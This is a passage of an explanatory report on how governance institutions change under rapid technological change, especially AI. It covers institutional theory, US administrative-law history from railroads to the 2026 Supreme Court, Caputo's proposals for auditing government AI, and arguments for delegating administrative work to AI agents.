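# How governance institutions may change in the long run under rapid technological change

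## What governance institutions are and why the speed of technology matters to them

A governance institution is a lasting body or set of rules through which a society makes, applies and enforces collective decisions. Examples include legislatures, courts, agencies and central banks, as well as constitutions, electoral laws and a tax office's appeals procedure. These institutions usually change more slowly than the technology around them. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that difference in speed matter more, because AI systems change the society that governments govern and can also do some of the governing, such as sorting benefit claims or picking tax returns for audit. What government will look like after several decades of such change is an open question. Most of the concepts for thinking about it come from economics, sociology and the study of technology, and most are older than modern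 AI.

The usual starting point is the economist Douglass North's *Institutions* (1991), which describes institutions as constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another. These constraints can be formal, like constitutions and property law, or informal, like customs, taboos and codes of conduct. North's Nobel prize lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), distinguishes institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organizations, which are the players. By this definition, the US Constitution is an institution and the Senate is an organization. People who write about government rarely keep to this distinction. A central bank, for example, is an organization, but it is also a standing set of rules about who may set interest rates. The broader sense of "institution", which covers both, suits questions about how government changes.

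A second distinction, within government, is between politics and administration. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) takes it from an 1887 essay by Woodrow Wilson. Politics concerns who decides, who makes the rules and how those people come to hold office. Administration is carrying out the decisions. A parliament's vote for a disability benefit is politics, and a caseworker's decision about whether one applicant's back injury qualifies is administration. The distinction blurs quickly because no statute can foresee every injury, so the caseworker has discretion, meaning the freedom to choose among lawful decisions in a particular case. Thousands of such choices determine what the benefit amounts to in practice. A change that looks purely administrative, such as having software handle the cases, can therefore also transfer some political power.

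### Why institutions last

Governance institutions are meant, in large part, to last. North argues that people devise institutions to create order and reduce uncertainty. A rule that the government rewrites whenever it likes does neither, even if every change is an improvement. North's example is capital markets, which do not develop where a ruler can seize assets at will, because lenders need some reason to believe that the ruler will hold back. In England, the Glorious Revolution of 1688 gave them that reason by putting Parliament above the crown.

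Existing rules also become easier to keep than to replace. Founding an institution takes a great deal of effort (North's example is the writing of the US Constitution in 1787), and people are reluctant to repeat it. People then learn skills that fit the rules, organizations form around them and sign contracts that assume them, and everyone comes to expect others to keep using them. The result is path dependence, meaning that the changes a society can easily make next depend on the institutions it has already had.

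Path dependence is compatible with a lot of change. In *Nobel Lecture*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) distinguishes it from persistence, in which an institution survives in its original form. Costa Rica and Guatemala both belonged to the Kingdom of Guatemala, and both remade their institutions after independence. Guatemala's became much more repressive, in part because the two countries started with different farm sizes and indigenous populations. Acemoglu also measures the lasting influence of colonial conditions. Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive the local diseases, and settlers resisted being ruled purely for profit. Elsewhere, a small elite ran the colony to extract wealth from it. Across former colonies, the death rates that settlers faced centuries ago account for 41 percent of the present variation in the rule of law, which leaves more than half to other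 causes.

People who would lose from a change may also try to block it. Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish two kinds of losers. Economic losers are powerful groups whose income would fall, for example because a reform ends their monopoly, and whom nobody can compensate. Political losers fear losing power, and may block a change even if it would make them richer.

A small calculation, with invented numbers put into Acemoglu's model, shows how the fear of losing power works. An elite collects 10 a year as things stand. A new technology would raise that to 12, but with an even chance that the elite falls from power after the first year, and out of power it would get 4 a year for good. Write $u_C$, $u_A$ and $u_B$ for those three incomes, $p$ for the chance of losing power, and $\delta$ for how much the elite values next year's income relative to this year's. The elite blocks the technology whenever

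$$\delta\,p\,(u_A-u_B) > u_A-u_C$$

With these numbers, it blocks if $\delta$ is above one half, that is, unless it cares very little about the future. If the chance of losing power is cut to one in five, it never blocks, however patient it is. Far-sighted rulers can therefore be more conservative than short-sighted ones. Reform can also be more likely when rulers feel safe than in turbulent times, which is a problem for the view that upheaval makes change easier.

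The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) describes a commitment problem on both sides that makes it hard to compensate those who would lose from reform. An elite that promises reform can break that promise once the pressure is gone. Reformers who promise to compensate the elite have no reason to pay once the elite has given up power.

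### How they change anyway

Most institutional change is gradual. North's best example is the law of trade in medieval and early modern Europe. Guild merchants began with codes of conduct and threatened to ostracize anyone who broke them. They carried the codes along the trade routes, so that the laws of Pisa passed into the sea codes of Marseilles, and states slowly took over enforcement. Each step benefited the merchants who took it, and over several centuries these steps produced a different legal order that nobody had planned.

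Legislators can change formal rules in a day, but the norms that make people treat rules as legitimate change much more slowly. North argued that revolutionary change is therefore "never as revolutionary as its supporters desire". After independence, several Latin American republics adopted constitutions modelled on that of the United States, but one by one they returned to centralized bureaucratic rule.

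Larger breaks do happen, sometimes peacefully. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the peaceful ones using two kinds of power. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005), which they wrote with Johnson, defines de jure power as what political institutions allot, such as the right to vote or to issue decrees. De facto power comes from wealth, organization or the ability to bring crowds into the streets. When the poor organize and can credibly threaten a revolt, they know that their strength will probably fade and that any concession may then be withdrawn. The elite can make its promise believable by giving up some de jure power, for example by extending the vote. Acemoglu explains a good deal of democratization this way.

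Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "critical juncture" for a period of disruption in which such breaks become likely. During these periods, small differences between societies can have large effects, and the same shock can send two countries in opposite directions. Rulers in the Russian and Habsburg empires resisted railways and factories because they expected discontent or revolution to follow. In the United States, industry grew fast and a few companies gained great political influence, until reformers in the early twentieth century brought in antitrust laws, a federal income tax and the Federal Reserve. A juncture can also end with no working institutions, as in Syria and Libya after the Arab Spring. Acemoglu counts the present age of AI as a critical juncture, along with European colonialism and the spread of industrial technology. He argues that existing institutions and the choices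 people make now may fundamentally affect what AI does to the economy and politics.

### When technology moves faster than government

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. In a popular version from 2009, the writer Larry Downes said that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

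The idea is much older than the phrase, and appears in the theory of cultural lag that the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed in 1922. Ogburn divided culture into a material part (tools, machines, buildings) and the customs, laws and forms of organization by which people adjust to it. In modern societies, he thought, most changes begin in the material part. The adjustments come later, and meanwhile people live under arrangements made for conditions that no longer exist. In his detailed example, machinery made work more dangerous years before the law provided workers with compensation for industrial accidents. A 1924 review of his book, *Social Change*, listed compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labor laws among the late adjustments to industrial life. Ogburn accepted that ideas sometimes influence machines instead, and held that the length and harm of each lag had to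 be measured case by case. But since material change was speeding up, he expected lags to accumulate, perhaps until people cleared them all at once in a revolution. Anyone who believes AI will compress a century of change into a decade has reason to take that possibility seriously.

Passing laws faster, which Ogburn's account favours, does not by itself solve the dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. People could control a technology in its early stages, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The dilemma is therefore an information problem at the start and a power problem at the end. A parliament that acts in the first month still faces the information problem. Power also has several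 requirements. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support among them, and a government may have three of these and lack the fourth. When a technology spreads quickly, governments have less time between learning enough to justify control and losing the power to impose it, and they may have no time at all.

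Collingridge advised making decisions that people can correct later, rather than concluding that control is hopeless. That means keeping several technical options available, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

Some writers also defend slow governance. In 1999, Stewart Brand described civilization as six layers that change at different speeds. From fastest to slowest, they are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The caption to the original diagram, which Saffo and Brand (2015) revisited in *Pace Layers Thinking*, reads "The fast layers innovate; the slow layers stabilize." In this scheme, governance restrains commerce, pays for infrastructure that no business would build, and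 absorbs shocks from the faster layers. The Long Now Foundation's *Pace Layers framework* states that the job of governance "is to be slow", and that it can still be innovative and responsive, though sudden changes are probably a mistake. Pace layers are a metaphor that isn't based on measurements, and they give no way to distinguish useful stability from mere delay. They are still a useful corrective, because discussions of the pacing problem tend to count every year of delay as a loss, when some of that delay provides the predictability that North thought institutions exist to create.

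North's standard for a good system was adaptive efficiency, the capacity of flexible institutions to survive shocks and keep learning. The systems that have it developed slowly, and North admitted that nobody knows how to create it quickly.

### Equilibrium

An arrangement is an equilibrium if it persists because no actor with the power to change it gains by doing so. Suppose two villages share an irrigation channel and draw water on alternate days. As long as both keep this rule, each earns 3 a season. A village that breaks it and draws water every day earns 5 in the first season, but then its neighbour does the same, and both earn 1 a season from then on. In total, the village that broke the rule first is ahead after one season, level after two and behind from the third. If both villages expect to farm there for years, neither gains by breaking the rule alone, so they don't need police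 to enforce it. As North noted, such cooperation is easiest when the players are few, deal with each other repeatedly and know how the others have behaved. An unfair rule can last just as well if breaking it would leave the worse-off village even worse off.

If one village gets a deep well and a pump, it can earn 4 a season even after the rule has collapsed. Breaking the rule would then earn it 5 in the first season and 4 in every later one, compared with 3 a season for keeping it. The rule will not last, although nobody has amended it or changed their mind about whether it was just. Technology can undo an institution in this way by changing what each party can get without the other. Bullock and colleagues regard liberal institutions as an equilibrium of this kind, which depends on the technology of its time. In their account, state and society are balanced in what Acemoglu and Robinson call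 a narrow corridor.

### Four paths

Institutions under pressure from fast technological change may take any of four paths.

On the adaptation path, people reform existing institutions or found new ones to deal with a technology, while keeping authority themselves. For example, a legislature might create an agency to license advanced AI systems.

Delegation means handing a task or decision to another agent, in this report usually an AI system, while formally keeping the authority. For example, a ministry delegates when it lets software decide benefit claims but the minister remains answerable for them.

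Slow absorption means that existing institutions adopt AI gradually and shape it as much as it shapes them. Courts and tax offices would still be recognizable after decades, though their tools and jobs would have changed.

A new equilibrium is a different and lasting balance of power, for example between a state and its citizens, or between governments and the companies that control the most capable AI. It can arise without anyone choosing it, as with the well and the pump.

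These paths can combine, and one can follow another. Delegation may be a way to adapt. For example, a new safety agency that cannot hire enough engineers might use AI systems to inspect other AI systems, and its staff would keep their authority as long as they could check the results and overrule them. Slow absorption may become a different path after thirty years if the officials who once did the work by hand have retired and no one left can take it back.

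## The case that institutions will adapt through new rules and new agencies

The best reason to expect adaptation is that governments have adapted before to technologies that at first overwhelmed them. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, a law scholar at Johns Hopkins University, makes this argument from US history. He counts three waves of technology since the mid-nineteenth century and argues that after each one, Congress and the courts worked out a new settlement, a stable legal compromise over how much power expert agencies hold and how they are overseen. He thinks AI could make a fourth settlement possible.

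### The capability-accountability trap

A government needs expertise to govern complex technology, but that expertise makes the government harder to oversee. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap. He defines capability as the ability to process information, coordinate people and carry out solutions on the scale a problem demands. Accountability means that the public can direct what government does and the law restrains arbitrary power.

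Scrutability is how easily outsiders can understand what an institution decided, why, and who was responsible. A nineteenth-century judge could work out whether a town had the authority to grant a licence, but a judge today cannot tell whether an agency chose the right parameters for a computer model of drifting soot, and neither can most legislators or voters. Outsiders can't usefully contest a decision they don't understand, but an agency simple enough for everyone to understand might not be able to do its job.

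Caputo describes a recurring cycle. It begins with a capability crisis, in which a new technology creates problems that existing institutions cannot handle. Government responds by becoming more specialized and complicated, and the people meant to oversee it lose track of what it is doing. After some years of conflict, Congress and the courts agree on rules that narrow this accountability gap enough for the arrangement to last until the next technology arrives.

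Lawmakers and judges use the same three devices each time. They allocate authority so that it is clear who decides what, they make agencies follow a procedure and keep a record that a court can review, and they force agencies and companies to disclose information. These devices let a judge oversee experts without redoing their work, but they also mean that judges mostly check how an agency reached its decision and seldom whether the decision was right.

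### Railroads and the first settlement

American railroads grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890. They charged some customers far more than others, and neither courts nor state legislatures knew how to work out a fair rate. Safety law was also inadequate. When one train ran into another near Boston in 1871 and killed 29 passengers, investigators found that the company had broken no law.

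In 1869, two years before the crash, Massachusetts had set up an expert railroad commission. Its specialists used the industry's own tools, such as statistics and standardized accounts. Other states soon founded commissions, but these could do little about lines that crossed several states. Rates charged inside Illinois could ruin Iowa farmers who shipped grain to Chicago, and in 1886 the Supreme Court barred states from regulating interstate traffic. Congress responded in 1887 by creating the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first modern federal regulatory agency. Its five members had fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for cause.

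The Interstate Commerce Commission did badly at first. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never clearly given the commission the power to set future rates, and by the end of the decade the commission did little more than collect data. Congress then explicitly granted that power in the Hepburn Act of 1906 and the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910. Judges began to leave technical analysis to the commission while deciding questions of law themselves, which completed the division of authority.

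The other two devices came from the courts in the same years. In 1912 the Supreme Court upheld orders that made carriers keep uniform accounts and file full reports. In 1913 it held that judges could examine the commission's record to see whether it had enough evidence and had treated the parties fairly. The commission also had to hold hearings and base its decisions on a written record, so that the carriers could see the grounds for them.

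The defeat of 1897 arguably strengthens the case for adaptation, because Congress repaired the first attempt after it failed. But Caputo concedes that conflict within the parties and decades of organizing by farmers shaped railroad regulation as much as the complexity of railroads did, so the repair was not automatic.

### The New Deal and the Administrative Procedure Act

By 1933 about 13 million Americans, a quarter of the workforce, had no job, and state relief funds had run out. Courts could settle disputes between particular parties, and a railroad commission could supervise one industry, but neither could steer a national economy. The federal government responded by creating more than twenty agencies in 1933 and 1934. The Social Security system, which followed soon after, depended on punch cards, which its staff used to register 26 million workers in four months.

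These agencies were useful because of their scale, but it also made them hard to check. A farmer, for example, could not test the statistics behind a national crop quota. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, partly because Congress had delegated too much of its power. That same year, the Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that Congress could protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal at will. It gave way on the larger question of federal power to regulate the economy in 1937, after President Roosevelt threatened to add justices.

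The lasting compromise was the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which still governs federal agencies. It divides their work into rulemaking, which sets general standards, and adjudication, which decides individual cases, and it lets courts review both. An agency that wants a new rule normally has to publish a proposal, take written comments from the public, and explain its final choice. The Act extended the railroad era's methods of allocating authority, reviewing procedure and requiring disclosure to the whole government. These methods could not make mass administration comprehensible to ordinary people, but in Caputo's account they gave it procedural legitimacy.

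### Computers and *Chevron*

From the 1960s, Congress told agencies to control hazards that people could often detect only with instruments and models. Agencies had to decide, for example, how much lead in the air endangers health and what chance of a reactor failure is acceptable. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) modelled how pollution spreads, and the results were legally binding on companies, even though the models rested on disputed assumptions.

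Judges had trouble even reading the statutes, which were full of technical terms. In 1984 the Supreme Court had to decide what counted as a "stationary source" of pollution in *Chevron v. NRDC*. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly told his colleagues, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The case produced a similar rule, known as *Chevron* deference, under which courts would accept any reasonable reading by the agency where a statute was ambiguous.

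The courts became stricter about procedure as they gave agencies more freedom on substance. In rulings of 1971 and 1983, they required an agency to show that it had considered the relevant factors, the reasonable alternatives and the main counterarguments. Agencies also had to disclose more, as the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 opened their files, later laws required environmental impact statements, and the White House demanded cost-benefit analysis from 1981. By 1985 a single large pollution rule could have to meet requirements from all three eras.

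### What the layers cost

Each settlement added procedures and removed almost none. Caputo uses the term "scrutability tax" for the delay, expense and defensive paperwork that the accumulated procedures impose on government. He says, for example, that it took three years to change one number, the federal limit on fine particles (soot).

EPA announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider the limit. Its *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) lowered the permitted annual average from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre and left the daily limit unchanged. EPA (2024) counted nearly 700,000 written comments on the proposal. The rule's explanation ran to about 200 pages, although the 1946 Act requires only a "concise general statement". Caputo's summary is a little unfair, since EPA also revised its public air quality index and its monitoring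 network, but the central decision was to change one number, the annual limit.

The dispute continued after the rule was final. Under President Trump, EPA asked a federal appeals court to throw out the agency's own soot limit. Daly (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* that a unanimous panel refused on 26 June 2026. In July another court gave EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that violate the limit, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. The delay did bring some predictability, because EPA's new leaders could not get rid of the limit just by telling a court that they no longer agreed with it.

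The burden of these procedures falls unevenly. Large companies can afford lawyers and technical studies, and agency staff read their comments closely because those comments preview later lawsuits. A parent of an asthmatic child who sends in a form letter gets much less attention. Firms that have learned to use the procedures have a reason to defend them. Tax-preparation companies, for example, have lobbied against simpler filing systems that would take away customers. These companies fit Acemoglu and Robinson's category of economic losers. Caputo thinks such resistance helps explain why the internet changed American life so much more than it changed American government.

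### The Supreme Court cuts back

Since 2022 the Supreme Court has undone much of the third settlement and some of the second. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it required agencies to have clear authorization from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024) it ended *Chevron* deference, so judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. In *Jarkesy* (2024) it held that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial when the agency seeks civil penalties. The agency had previously been able to bring these cases before its own judges.

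The largest change came on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause in March 2025. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the firing was lawful, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* but made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a separate, narrower decision that day, in which the Court held that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case. Meanwhile, the White House has been cutting staff, closing agencies and making some career officials removable at will.

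Caputo reads all this as an attempt to make government scrutable again by moving power to people whom judges and voters can identify, such as the president, Congress and the courts themselves, rather than as plain hostility to agencies. His best evidence is two decisions from 2025 in which the same Court sided with agencies. In one, it told judges to defer to agencies on how far an environmental review must go, which reduced procedural demands. In the other, it declined to revive the limits on delegation that it had used in 1935.

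He agrees with the Court that government has become too hard to understand, but he rejects its remedy. Moving a technical question from an engineer to a judge doesn't make it less technical, and voters still can't follow thousands of decisions when one elected person is in charge of every agency. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, wrote that the agencies' powers had simply passed to the president and that elections could not be the only check.

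*The Death of Administrative Law* gives a less hopeful reading of the Court's recent record, in which the justices distrust the whole idea of controlling agencies by reviewing how they deliberated and are replacing it with their own limits that apply before an agency acts. If that is right, a new settlement that depends on judges reviewing an agency's process may not appeal to them much, however good the process.

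The retrenchment also doesn't fit Caputo's cycle, as he acknowledges. In the earlier rounds, agencies gained new powers and then faced a backlash. This time the backlash came even though government had gained little from the internet or from earlier AI. The history therefore shows that institutions can adapt, but not that another round is due. The case for a fourth settlement has to rest on how AI might change oversight.

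### The proposed fourth settlement

Caputo claims that AI could make complicated government easier to understand. An agency could publish a chatbot that explains a proposed rule and cites the documents behind each answer. It could group hundreds of thousands of comments by the objection they raise. Congressional staff could ask an AI system which assumptions drive a cost estimate and how the estimate would change under different ones. Current systems could do all of this, though agencies would still have to test for invented answers and slanted explanations.

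How much AI would help depends on the decision. Benefit claims suit AI best, because officials apply fairly fixed criteria to a huge number of cases. For something like the soot limit, AI could make the record easier to read without settling the science. For choices about values, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, Caputo wants AI to set out the options and people to choose. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) discusses the wider question of when officials should hand decisions over at all.

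Agencies that use AI would need oversight of their own, so he proposes three additions to administrative law. To see how they would fit together, suppose a benefits agency decides 200,000 disability claims a year and buys an AI system that reads each file and recommends approval or refusal. A caseworker makes the final decision.

**The Model and System Dossier** would extend the administrative record to AI. The agency would have to document what the system does, what data went into it, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, and how staff will notice if it gets worse. The agency would also log every change, name the responsible officials and set out the vendor's obligations. In the invented case, the dossier records that the system only advises, that it was trained on past decisions, and that its results matched those of a panel of senior examiners on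 91 percent of 5,000 test claims. It also records how often caseworkers overrule the system, since people tend to accept what a computer recommends. A caseworker who never overrules it in a year may not be checking its recommendations.

**The material-model-change trigger** determines when an update to a system needs a public process. Minor updates would go into the log. An update would count as material if it significantly changed outcomes, the reasons behind them or the people they affect. Suppose the vendor retrains the system, and the agency runs the old and new versions on last year's claims. Overall approvals fall from 38 to 37 percent, within the two-point margin the agency had set in advance. But among the 16,000 claimants with chronic pain, approvals fall from 40 to 28 percent, because the new version gives more weight to scans and less to work history.

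That is 1,920 fewer approvals, which accounts for nearly all of the one-point fall. Testing only the total would have missed it. Under Caputo's proposal, the agency would have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effect. If the new version in practice requires scans that the written regulation does not, the agency has changed its rule and would have to follow the ordinary amendment process, including public comment.

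Under **deference to audit**, when someone sues over an agency's decision, judges would ask whether the agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had independent auditors confirm that it met the required standards. If so, they would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable, instead of evaluating the algorithm themselves or simply trusting the agency's expertise. If the agency had skipped the audit, they would review the decision much more sceptically.

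A claimant could still win by finding a specific flaw. For example, the agency might defend the new version by saying that it corrects past mistakes about chronic pain. The claimant could use the dossier to show that only 40 of the 5,000 test claims involved chronic pain, which is far too few to support that defence when about one in twelve real claims does. A court could then order the agency to reconsider the 11,520 chronic-pain claims it refused during the year, and leave the other decisions in place. An appeal that exposes a fault in the system can therefore correct thousands of decisions, while an appeal against a human examiner normally corrects one.

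The auditors could come from a unit inside the agency, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit body), and a central office that reviews the highest-stakes systems. All of them would need more technical staff than they have now.

The dossier could become one more layer of paperwork. Caputo responds that the proposal succeeds only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what agencies do. In the invented case, having a second person check all 200,000 claims made each year would take 200,000 hours, at an hour a claim. Building the test of 5,000 claims takes 10,000 hours, at two hours a claim. If the total number of claims doubles, the time needed to check every claim also doubles, while the time needed to build the test hardly changes.

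But the saving depends on how often the system changes. If a new version arrived every month and each needed a fresh test, the audit would take 120,000 hours. Some systems may change too continuously for this approach to work at all. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* argues that review after the fact can't sustain accountability when systems keep learning and set their own intermediate objectives. The trigger partly addresses this by requiring a check before an altered system goes on deciding cases, but it works only if an agency can tell one version from the next.

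In the longer run, Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to verify the goal a system was pursuing and the considerations it used. Courts could then return to reviewing the substance of decisions and drop some of the procedures now used as a substitute. He presents this as speculation, and his three proposals do not depend on it.

### Broughel's objection

The economist James Broughel doubts that better tools would produce better government. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel 2026) responds to a magazine essay in which Caputo made a broader case for AI in bureaucracy, but the objection also applies to the fourth settlement. Broughel argues that Caputo describes how agencies produce decisions but leaves out what the people in them want. Officials who settle on a policy first and justify it afterwards would use AI to write more convincing justifications, so the public would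 see more analysis but no better decisions.

He thinks AI could also make the information agencies receive less reliable. Writing a detailed comment on a proposed rule used to take expertise and money, so a good comment was a rough sign that the sender knew the subject and had a real stake in it. Quality no longer shows this once anyone can generate an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing. Agencies may start to discount all comments, which would give knowledgeable people less reason to write. Even before generative AI, investigators for New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 repeal of internet rules were fabricated.

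Caputo replied in a note printed above Broughel's essay. He accepts that agencies might put on a show of openness while working much as before, and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he argues that very capable AI could itself change agencies' incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly. Officials who expect outsiders to find weak assumptions in their analysis have a reason to fix them.

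This answer works better for some decisions than for others. In the benefits case, an auditor doesn't need to believe the agency's explanations, because she can run the system on test claims. No similar test exists for an agency head who chose a pollution limit for political reasons and then asked for 200 pages to justify it. Outsiders with good AI could still show that the 200 pages are weak, but that would matter only if someone with power cared. Caputo admits that AI cannot make Congress supervise agencies if its members don't want to. For public comments, he suggests confirming that senders are real people and counting form letters only as a sign of public interest. That would deal with most of the millions of fabricated comments, but it would not restore the signal that Broughel says polished writing used to carry.

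### Conditions that favour adaptation

To adapt, institutions need capable staff before they need good rules. Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about government technology, told the Senate in January 2024 that agencies under tight constraints on AI could still cause the harms those constraints should prevent, and that agencies embracing AI could still miss its benefits. Pahlka (2024) argued that the outcome would depend on whether agencies had the capacity and competence to use AI thoughtfully. Niskanen Center's *AI in government* likewise expects benefits to depend far more on incentives, governance and organizational capacity than on which tools agencies choose.

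The Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led for its first four months in 2025, promised to modernize U.S. federal technology. But Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* finds that its hurried work may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI. A government that loses experts while buying AI systems may also lose the people who could audit those systems.

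AI systems have to remain open to inspection. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that gains in AI capability must not make systems harder to scrutinize, and the fourth settlement would be impossible if they did. An agency's contracts also need to give it the right to test what it buys and a realistic way to change suppliers. Otherwise, a vendor can cite trade secrecy to avoid an auditor's difficult questions.

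The political condition may be the hardest to meet. Caputo expects a crisis to help because it weakens the interests that block reform in normal times. The calculation from Acemoglu's model gives a reason to doubt this, since people who fear losing power may resist change more strongly in turbulent times. The New Deal fits Caputo's view, but the Administrative Procedure Act came thirteen years after the first of the new agencies.

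Finally, it helps if the problem stays much the same while lawmakers learn. In 1897 the Interstate Commerce Commission lost a dispute over who may set a fair railroad rate. Congress could repair the commission in 1906 because railroads still raised the same question. If a legislature needs nine years to correct its first law on AI, the systems it had in mind may no longer be in use.

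## The case for handing government functions to AI systems

Advocates of delegation want AI systems to do much of the government's work, instead of relying on lawmakers to keep up with AI. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) make the boldest version of this case in *The Agentic State*. They expect agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions as well as producing text, to change government as much as the invention of the bureaucratic state did in the nineteenth century.

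Advocates of AI agents in government complain that digital government has mostly moved paper forms onto websites. Some governments now bundle the services people need at a major life event, so that new parents, for example, can register a birth and apply for leave together. But the bundle doesn't help a single mother who is not a citizen, gives birth in a different jurisdiction and has nowhere secure to live. Designing for every such case by hand costs too much. Even in Estonia, a small country with advanced digital services, reworking the services for major life events cost millions of euros. An AI agent could assemble the right services for this mother, in her own language, at almost no extra cost. In the back office, agents would decide routine files and pass only unusual ones to officials. These two promises conflict a little, because her file is the kind that agents would pass on.

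### How discretion moved from officials to designers

Computers took over many official decisions long before AI agents existed. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced the change in two areas of Dutch government. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion. The officials who awarded Dutch student grants once knew most of their applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could afford to study without a grant.

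The grants office began to mechanize in the mid-1960s. At first the computer stored records and printed letters, but each automated step required standardized information from the step before it, so officials had less and less room for judgment. By the early 1980s they did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. The office had become a screen-level bureaucracy, in which people still handle the cases but software largely determines the result. By about 2000 students were entering their own data, and the agency was building a system that would take income figures straight from the tax authorities. Bovens and Zouridis call the end point a system-level bureaucracy, in which software alone decides ordinary cases and an official looks at a case only if the citizen objects.

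Speeding fines were also automated after 1990. Previously, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera records the car, a computer sends a fixed fine, and a missing sign makes no difference.

Advocates can point to gains in impartiality and legal quality. A computer's decision isn't swayed by what an official happens to notice, such as which applicants came by car. Research that Bovens and Zouridis cite found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems, programs that apply coded rules, supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision, because officials then relied on it too much. This counts against the view that keeping a person involved makes automation safe.

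Discretion moved to the designers, who have to settle what a vague term means before any case arises. Their choice then applies to everyone. At the grants agency, designers turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and a court rejected their reading of the law. Bovens and Zouridis regard such work as a form of lawmaking that parliament should be able to check. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that newer AI systems also move discretion between levels and professional roles rather than simply reducing it.

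### Artificial discretion and artificial bureaucrats

Expert systems work only where someone can write out the rules, but AI that learns from data can go further. *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy, 2019) introduced the term "artificial discretion" for the use of AI to augment or automate administrative discretion. Young and colleagues compare AI with real officials, who make poor predictions about, for example, whether a child needs foster care. Officials also decide differently from their colleagues, and worse when they are tired. Some are prejudiced or corrupt, and all are expensive to employ on semi-routine work like permits. AI could improve on each of these points, and Young and colleagues see no economic reason for government to prefer human labour.

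Young and colleagues describe three levels of AI use. The most modest is turning images, sensor readings or text into structured data, as when software reads the amount on a handwritten cheque. The next is decision support, in which AI finds patterns or makes predictions and an official decides. The last is full automation, which they recommend mainly for tasks that need little discretion, such as issuing a parking ticket, rather than tasks that need a lot, such as intervening in a domestic dispute. They admit that nobody knows at what level of discretion AI becomes less effective than people.

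An "artificial bureaucrat", a term from a 2020 paper by Bullock and Kim, is an AI agent that fills a role in an organization alongside human staff. In a benefits office, software that extracts a diagnosis from a medical report would be an example of artificial discretion. An artificial bureaucrat would run the whole case, asking the claimant for missing documents, consulting the doctor, making the decision and answering questions about it afterwards.

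### What general AI would change

Bullock and colleagues extend both ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They expect AGI to affect individual decisions, the structure of agencies, and democratic input.

One argument for handing government functions to AI systems is that if AGI is cheaper, faster and more accurate than officials, good governance would all but require agencies to use it for most tasks. To prepare a policy recommendation, for example, an agency could have one AI agent review licensing rules while another checked the case law and a third contacted outside parties. An official would then approve or reject the recommendation.

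Bullock and colleagues also think better AI could make government fairer, and give American tax audits as an example. The tax agency often audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. A more capable system could consider a claimant's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. On this view, past automation did harm partly because the software was too simple, so advocates can argue that better AI would avoid some of its failures.

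An agency might become one large AI system that copies itself whenever work piles up, or it might keep its hierarchy, with AI agents in the posts that people used to hold. Either form might ease the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting an agent to act for whoever appointed it when the agent knows more and may have different goals. AI systems could carry out a legislature's instructions without relying on officials who have their own aims.

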